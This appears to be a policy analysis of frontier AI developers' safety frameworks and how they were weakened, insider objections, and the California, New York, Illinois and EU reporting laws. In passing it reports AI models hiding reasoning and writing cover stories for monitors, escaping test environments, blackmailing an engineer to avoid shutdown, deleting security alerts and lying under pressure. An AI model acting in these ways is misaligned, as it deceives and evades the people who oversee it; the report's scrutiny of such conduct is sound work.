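Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME in remarks quoted by Gallagher that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

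Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so everyone involved had a reason to find that a model had not crossed one. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

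His point matters because it concerns the honesty of the reports. A strict rule can make a report less reliable if the people who apply the rule also run the tests, and a developer may admit sooner that a model has a dangerous ability if admitting it carries less risk. Anthropic could instead have relieved this pressure by keeping the rule and letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

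Weakening a rule may also shift disputes to other questions. In February 2026, OpenAI accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cybersecurity, and the dispute was then over which safeguards that rating required.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had one of the few rules that anyone could check with a single number. In its framework of August 2025, it set a limit based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies when it is under pressure to do so. A model that lied at least half of the time was not fit for deployment. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

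xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. There is a sensible idea behind this, since MASK measures what a model claims in conversation, and programmers mostly want working code. But coding agents also report on their own work, for example on whether a program passes its tests, and a user who cannot trust those reports may put faulty software into use. The same kind of fault contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control of a model, which the limit was meant to address, is arguably greater for one that acts by itself.

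The larger problem is that xAI exempted the model after it had the score. Zhu quotes the rule from the next version of the framework, where it sets the limit "for system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. A rule does not constrain a company that can exempt a model after the model has failed.

Later that year, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a dishonesty rate of 49%, one point under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but must mean dishonesty, because she describes it as just below the limit.) A model could lie almost half of the time on this test and still comply, so the limit was generous as well as easy to check.

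In June 2026 xAI removed the numerical limit on the MASK score from its framework and published no account of the revision. It now decides whether each risk is acceptable using criteria that include "a margin of security". Readers of the 2025 model cards could check whether xAI had kept its rule by comparing the score with the limit, but readers of cards under the new framework have only xAI's judgment that the risk is acceptable.

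### Is competition the reason?

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts. They reasoned that frontier models cost billions of dollars and that the investors and computing providers who fund them will not accept safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded for safety, they argued, would have to behave much like any other.

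They were right about what happened to Anthropic's main promise. It is harder to establish whether they were right about the cause, since a company under commercial pressure could give the same public explanation as one worried about careless rivals. Kaplan's and Karnofsky's remarks are consistent with either motive.

The frameworks provide better evidence that competition matters. Within ten months, three leading developers revised theirs to state that rivals' conduct could affect their own precautions. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a provision in September 2025 that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors. Anthropic followed in February 2026. But competition does not explain every change. Microsoft attributed its new timetable for updates to regulatory obligations.

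Competition does not always lead developers to weaken their rules. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new requirements that slow the company's releases, including structured arguments for safety and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Twelve days later Anthropic, which had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company described the delays as costly and denied that a particular security or safety risk had prompted them.

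Anthropic thus voluntarily did in November what it had declined to promise in February. This counts against the strongest form of Hermle and Leicht's argument, that investors would never tolerate such a step. But the delay lasted only six weeks, and it came after months of public alarm about the Hugging Face attack, at a time when OpenAI had also paused some of its training. It does not show what Anthropic would do without public scrutiny and with rivals that were not slowing down.

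### When is a revision an honest correction?

Some weakenings improve a framework. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between tests of its models from three months to six, because it had found that frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests. In Zhu's study, a longer interval is a weakening, but if the tests did improve, the reports became more reliable. Companies wrote the first frameworks before they had much experience of applying them, so they probably got some rules wrong.

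*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, defends the larger change on similar grounds. It concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. A promise that everyone expects a company to break does harm if governments and staff rely on it. The analysis adds that whether the change does any good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

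People had already relied on the promise, which weakens this defence. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many had made important decisions because of it. If Anthropic had doubted for some time that it could stop alone, it could have warned them earlier. The argument could also excuse any company that dropped a rule, since the company can always claim that it would not have kept the rule.

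A company that changes a rule long before it affects a model, and explains the change, has a better claim to be correcting a mistake rather than retreating. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, although it left many of the individual changes unclear. An earlier revision, in May 2025, was less well timed. It came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, a model for which Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help with biological weapons. The revision narrowed the range of insiders that Anthropic's security standard had to protect against. Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, and they may well be sound, but outsiders had little time to examine them.

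xAI's conduct is the hardest of the three to defend as correction. It set a numerical limit, exempted a model that had failed it, and later removed the number without explanation. Perhaps MASK was a poor test for the purpose. If so, xAI could have published that argument and proposed a better test before releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. For most revisions this would take a few pages. Readers of the next safety report would then know which rules it had to meet, although a company could still weaken those rules.

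## Who has objected, and what did the objections achieve?

Former and current staff, researchers at rival companies, independent analysts and watchdog groups have all objected, some to what developers report and others to how safely or how fast they build their models. Complaints about a particular document have had the quickest results. Several developers also slowed down in 2026, as many critics wanted, but their models' misbehaviour explains the slowdown at least as well as the criticism does.

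### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. They did not trust every company to share it voluntarily. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account, and broad confidentiality agreements prevent staff from speaking. They asked companies to accept four principles:

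- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay or shares that a person has already earned.
- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- It will let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

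The principle on confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might decide too readily that the other channels had failed. To limit this risk, the signatories agreed that staff should first use an anonymous process if the company has an adequate one, but they did not say who would judge whether it was adequate.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, explains why the letter treats trade secrets and confidential information differently. Saunders defines a trade secret as information that would help another organisation replicate a system, harming the company's competitive position. Confidential information is anything the company has not published, including internal discussions. Under these definitions, an employee could disclose that a company had skipped a safety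 test without revealing a trade secret.

### What keeps insiders quiet

Contracts and money were the first obstacles. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity he already owned because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company when he left. OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage that began in May 2024, before the letter, so the letter probably did not cause the reversal.

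Employees who exposed poor safety reporting could not count on legal protection. Ordinary whistleblower rules protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company that published a thin safety report in 2024, or none, had usually broken only a voluntary promise.

Staff may also fear for their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a warning to everyone still at the company.

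OpenAI had dismissed more staff by October. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) took the dismissals as a sign that self-policing is dangerous. At the end of the month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that 20 House Democrats had pressed OpenAI about the fired safety researchers. The lawmakers asked Sam Altman, its chief executive, to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

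### Who should check the companies' work?

People outside a company can criticise it more freely than its employees can, but they have less information. Watchdogs and independent analysts work mostly from public documents, so they can show that a report is missing or contradicts another one, but not what the company found and left out. Researchers at rival companies know what competent testing involves, which helped Marks and Barak criticise the lack of a report on Grok 4, though neither could see xAI's unpublished results.

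Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who objected to the missing GPT-4.1 system card, argues that companies should not evaluate their own work. Gallagher's account of the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates his point. OpenAI wrote at the start of the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework.

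OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Adler and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it had written the rule and also interpreted it when a model triggered it, and its defence depended on an ability it could not measure well. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

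According to Transformer, Adler has also co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI. Standards written outside the companies would address part of his complaint, but someone would still have to check that the companies met them.

The Midas Project tracks changes to companies' safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Writing for the group, Gallagher extends Adler's argument by adding that companies also write the standards they grade themselves against. If a standard is easy to meet, even an honest auditor will pass the company. She prefers the American system for financial accounts, in which an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a government regulator oversees the nonprofit.

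Dean Ball, who was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by July 2026, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical details, but objects to letting the companies that have to comply write them.

Her comparison with accounting is weak because accountants largely agree on how to measure a company's profit, while researchers still disagree about how to find out whether a model is hiding an ability. A standards body could therefore make poor tests compulsory. It could avoid this at first by requiring developers to report only basic facts, such as which checkpoint they tested and how many attempts the model had.

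Watchtower mainly compares a company's conduct with its promises. In his critique of the companies' evaluations on the website AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman instead asked whether their evidence supported their conclusions. A company can fail to show this without breaking any promise.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Many of the warnings from staff in 2026 were about the dangers and pace of AI development rather than safety reports. By February, some experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had quit in protest or gone public with their concerns, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). The letter had a hundred times as many signatories as the 2024 letter,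 though asking for such tools probably takes less courage than accusing an employer of silencing its staff.

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on 8 September after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

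Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon also did not accuse either company of concealing test results. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would later cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

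He did make one remark that bears on reporting, saying that models' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. This supports the critics who doubt that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use, though developers had already disclosed such awareness in their own reports.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, but two Anthropic researchers publicly replied to Coxon and largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards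 better behavior".

Their agreement is good evidence of what some well-placed people at Anthropic believe, especially as the company was preparing to go public. It is weaker evidence of the risk itself, since Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate.

### The staff accounts of November 2026

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

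OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the employees were unnamed and that executives did not answer the specific allegation that they would put profits ahead of safety. Anthropic's statement about costs comes close to an answer, but it is a promise without evidence that the company would keep it.

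Other evidence supports parts of the account. In August, Altman had told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than an older model to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Six days after the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed some of it in an essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He cited delays to Anthropic's releases and training.

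It is unclear how widespread the concern is. The two dozen sources may have described the debate accurately, but their views may not represent those of their colleagues, and some of them worked outside the two companies.

The staff were complaining about safety, but ordinary system cards also don't cover models like these, because developers usually publish the cards when they release a model. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly fill this gap. In August the company disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release. The public therefore knew about the model three months before the staff accounts, but only because Anthropic had chosen to report on unreleased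 models too.

### What may bias the critics?

Employees of xAI's competitors gain if its reputation suffers, which is why Barak hesitated before criticising the company. Marks later made equally serious criticisms of the whole industry, including his own employer, so rivalry alone does not explain his views.

Coxon had little financial reason to exaggerate. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he still held OpenAI equity that could lose value if people took his warning seriously. His departure from the industry also counts against skeptics' long-held suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to make AI products seem all-powerful.

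Advocates have other interests. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and co-wrote both the account of Kokotajlo's case and the article on the October dismissals, so those two sources are not independent. Adler's nonprofit would benefit if companies adopted outside standards. The Midas Project exists to find broken promises, and Gallagher went further than her evidence when she suggested that Google's updated Deep Think ran on "an entirely new model". Alarming findings may also attract more support for groups that rely on donations.

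Executives who support the critics may have their own motives. When Amodei called for mandatory audits and risk assessments in November, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused him of seeking rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Sacks had earlier said the warnings were "becoming a panic". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers need, called the warnings "doomsday narratives".

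These interests matter most when outsiders have to take a critic's word, as with the anonymous staff accounts, and much less when the complaint is that a report is missing, since anyone can check that.

### What did the companies do next?

When a company acts soon after a complaint, the timing is weak evidence that the complaint caused the action, because the company may already have planned it. The evidence is stronger if the action addresses the complaint precisely and the company had shown no earlier sign of planning it.

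| Objection | What the company did next | Time taken | Evidence that the objection caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's non-disparagement terms (2024) | OpenAI backed down | Not established | Good: press coverage came first, and the retreat met his complaint |
| Mowshowitz asked which version of o1 OpenAI had tested (11 December 2024) | OpenAI named the checkpoints in a new section of the card | 8 days | Good: the section answered his question |
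| Adler and others criticised the lack of a GPT-4.1 card (15 April 2025) | OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub but published no card | 29 days | Moderate: Tom's Guide described the hub as a response to critics |
| Bankston called the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card "meager" (17 April 2025) | Google published its dangerous-capability results | 11 days | Weak: Google had already promised them |
| British lawmakers complained about Google's silence on testers (29 August 2025) | Google named three outside testers | At most 2 days | Good: Google had left the question open for months |
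| Marks and Barak criticised the lack of a Grok 4 report (July 2025) | xAI published a card | About five weeks at most | Weak: xAI may have needed the card for the EU |
| Stein-Perlman wrote that readers could not tell which tests decided a rating (June 2025) | OpenAI listed those tests separately in the GPT-6.2 card | 17 months | Weak: the delay is long and others had similar complaints |
| Adler and Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reading of its rules for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | OpenAI defended its reading | No revised framework by September | None: OpenAI did not concede the point |
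| Coxon resigned over the race between developers (8 September 2026) | Amodei called for the industry to slow down | 4 days | Weak: OpenAI's chief scientist had made a similar call two days before Coxon |
| House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause (by 31 October 2026) | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 | About 17 days | None: OpenAI did not wait for independent oversight before the release |
| Staff feared that unreleased models were unsafe (24 November 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to stricter rules and delays | Already under way | None for the published report, though private objections may have contributed |

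In the best-supported cases about reporting, the company already had the missing information. OpenAI knew which checkpoint it had tested, and Google knew who its testers were, so neither had to run a new test or delay a product to publish it. Critics had less success with larger requests. For example, OpenAI published some results for GPT-4.1, but none from dangerous-capability evaluations.

Some improvements did not last. After the criticism of Grok 4, xAI published several reports promptly, but its reports for two models in 2026 were late again. Critics also objected when xAI exempted a coding model from its limit on dishonesty. xAI later dropped the numerical limit, though the criticism may not have been the reason.

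It is difficult to credit the 2024 letter with any particular change. The week before it appeared, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, as VentureBeat reported. The committee followed the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI. Because board members sat on it, it was not the independent body the signatories wanted. Two years after the letter, Sayidali and colleagues still described AI employees as unable to speak freely.

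Criticism can also discourage disclosure. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, threatening to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Many people on social media attacked the company over the behaviour it had disclosed. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* raised the worry that other developers would respond by revealing less. The backlash does not seem to have had that effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose 2026 system cards include many bad results.

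### Did the critics slow development?

Nolan wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training "partly in response" to growing concern among researchers. But the pauses also followed incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems, and the companies used the time to investigate. They would have had a strong reason to pause even if no employee had signed a letter.

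Twenty days after Coxon resigned, OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributed the decision to the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, did not mention outside critics. She said that OpenAI had to balance keeping a model within its authorised scope against "avoiding laziness", and that the new model did better on laziness than earlier ones.

It is harder to tell whether objections caused Anthropic's delays. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He said the purpose was to improve safety guardrails. The Axios report did not cause the training delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay in it. Staff may have argued for the delay privately beforehand. If so, their objections achieved more than the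 public record shows, since companies rarely disclose who opposed a decision or why they changed it.

The public warnings had a clearer effect on politicians. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same bill. Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon, promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Democrats demanded new restrictions the day after the staff accounts appeared. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year. By the start of December, these demands had not produced a new federal law.

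## What do the new laws require, and have they changed practice?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety report by the day they release a new frontier model. The European Union (EU) also requires a report, but mainly for a regulator. These laws make some of the promises developers made in 2023 and 2024 legally binding. Their effect on what companies do is harder to show, because most leading developers were already publishing such reports on release day before California's law took effect in January 2026. No penalty under any of the four laws appears to have become public by December 2026.

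### What each law requires

California's law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

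A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must also publish summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework

A system card that includes this information is enough. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

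The voluntary promises left open when a report was due and what counted as a release. SB 53 requires the report before or at release, and defines a release as making the model available to a third party for use, whatever the company calls it. The law makes an exception for giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which fits a trial like the one Google ran for Deep Think with trusted testers. Google might also have claimed the exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the company said it was collecting feedback, but most people who open a free chatbot are using it rather than evaluating it.

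OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would now depend on how much computing power the company used to train it. That is a clearer test than whether a model is better than its rivals, but outsiders usually can't check it because developers rarely publish the figure.

The laws still require little detail. A developer could comply without reporting how many questions a test had, which tools the model could use, or what score would have changed the developer's decision.

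The other two states copied most of SB 53. The table also draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the Illinois dates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
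|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Safety report | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | To the regulator, by release; extension possible |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
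| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | Not required, but outside testing of some models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

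The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains in more detail how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Legislators weakened all three state laws before they took effect. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal models confidential. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.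 Illinois delayed its audits from 2027 to 2028. After concerns from Anthropic and others, legislators there also clarified who could carry out an audit and how auditors must protect company secrets, the Daily Herald reports.

### What can the public read?

| Document | Who can read it under the state laws |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone, with redactions |
| Report on a released model | Everyone, with redactions |
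| Summary of the risks of internal use, usually every three months | State officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | State officials; the public gets anonymised information once a year |
| Illinois audit report | Everyone, with redactions |

Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. Readers of the voluntary 2025 reports often could not tell whether a developer had withheld a result or had never run the test.

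The EU requires less public disclosure. Companies that sign the Code send their full risk report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act does require every developer to publish a summary of its training data, which is why SpaceXAI has one for Grok 4.5.

The public will therefore learn more about released models than about internal ones. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

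Even officials may hear little about some serious events, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the definition's four parts require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if escaping the test environment counted as that kind of deception, which is debatable.

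SB 53 also forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These provisions meet part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for in 2024, but they do not protect employees who warn the press or public. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

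### A report that comes three weeks late

Suppose a large developer releases a new frontier model worldwide on Monday 1 February 2027 and publishes its safety report on Monday 22 February.

In California and New York, a developer that releases a model without the required safety report is in breach from the day of release. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in each state. Neither law makes clear whether each day of delay counts as a separate violation. But New York sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns and runs the company, which suggests that a late safety report counts as only one violation.

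Illinois probably adds as much as another $1 million. The engrossed text delays the frameworks and audits until 2028 but gives no separate start date for release reports, so those reports seem to be due from January 2027.

In the EU, the same developer might not break any rule. Under the Code, it can send the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) after release, provided it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. If it sent the Office nothing, the fine could be far higher than in the United States. It could be up to 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

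The three American penalties total at most $3 million. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company like Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The embarrassment of a public finding that a company broke the law may matter more, but such a finding depends on the attorney general bringing a case.

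### GPT-5.3-Codex: the first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The company had no definitive proof that the model was at that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

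Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that a High rating for cybersecurity requires safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI did not appear to have these in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

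OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (working independently for long periods). It acknowledged that the existing wording could be read as requiring them regardless of autonomy.

If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, OpenAI probably broke it. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. OpenAI could argue that a precautionary High rating does not trigger every duty that comes with a confirmed one, but it called the safeguards associated with High "a necessary precaution" without excluding any of them.

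On OpenAI's reading, the question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The card contains evidence on both sides.

| Evidence that it lacked long-range autonomy | Evidence that it may have had it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's substitute tests and its experts' judgment, according to its spokesperson | OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy |
| It solved none of the multi-stage challenges in one set of tests by Irregular | It completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex |
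| It failed the hardest tests of evading defences | The US government's testers found it still made progress after tens of hours of analysis |

OpenAI counted a simulated attack as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, so the 12 successes don't show that the model can solve those attacks reliably. Still, OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. But for autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards, even though it had no good test to produce that evidence. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

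In one simulated attack, the model set off security alerts, then found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. The exercise included evading defences, so this doesn't show that the model would act against OpenAI on its own initiative. Apollo Research found that the model showed few signs of covert deception but had a strong ability to sabotage AI research when told to.

The good-faith exception in SB 53 might not protect OpenAI. It covers inaccurate statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misunderstanding could still be a violation. OpenAI's openness about the problem would help it mainly against a charge of misleading the public, and perhaps reduce any penalty.

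OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing its framework before the release. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that OpenAI had neither admitted to departing from its plan nor updated it beforehand. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the apparent breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own plans and may revise them.

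The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. It does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. The critics' reading of the rule is more convincing, but no court has decided the question.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On her account, the company's detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, which it can change freely.

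Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and nothing in the law prevents a company from keeping the two documents separate. There is also a reasonable argument for doing so. If a company could be fined for missing any goal in its policy, it would have a reason to delete the more ambitious ones. Separate documents let it keep goals that it cannot guarantee it will meet.

SB 53 requires a company to justify any material change to the framework it must have by law, but not a change to a separate voluntary policy. This drawback became clear in February, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic explained the decision at length, though the law did not require it to. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policy in part, because it also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

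New York's RAISE Act may make a framework with little detail harder to defend. California's law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, such as thresholds and safeguards, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's new oversight office can also write rules to implement the law, and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more.

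### Should the law set the standards?

According to Gallagher, Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The GPT-5.3-Codex card supports his point. OpenAI introduced its simulated network attacks in April 2025 and had expanded them three times by February 2026. A law that fixed the original set of attacks would soon have required companies to run an outdated test.

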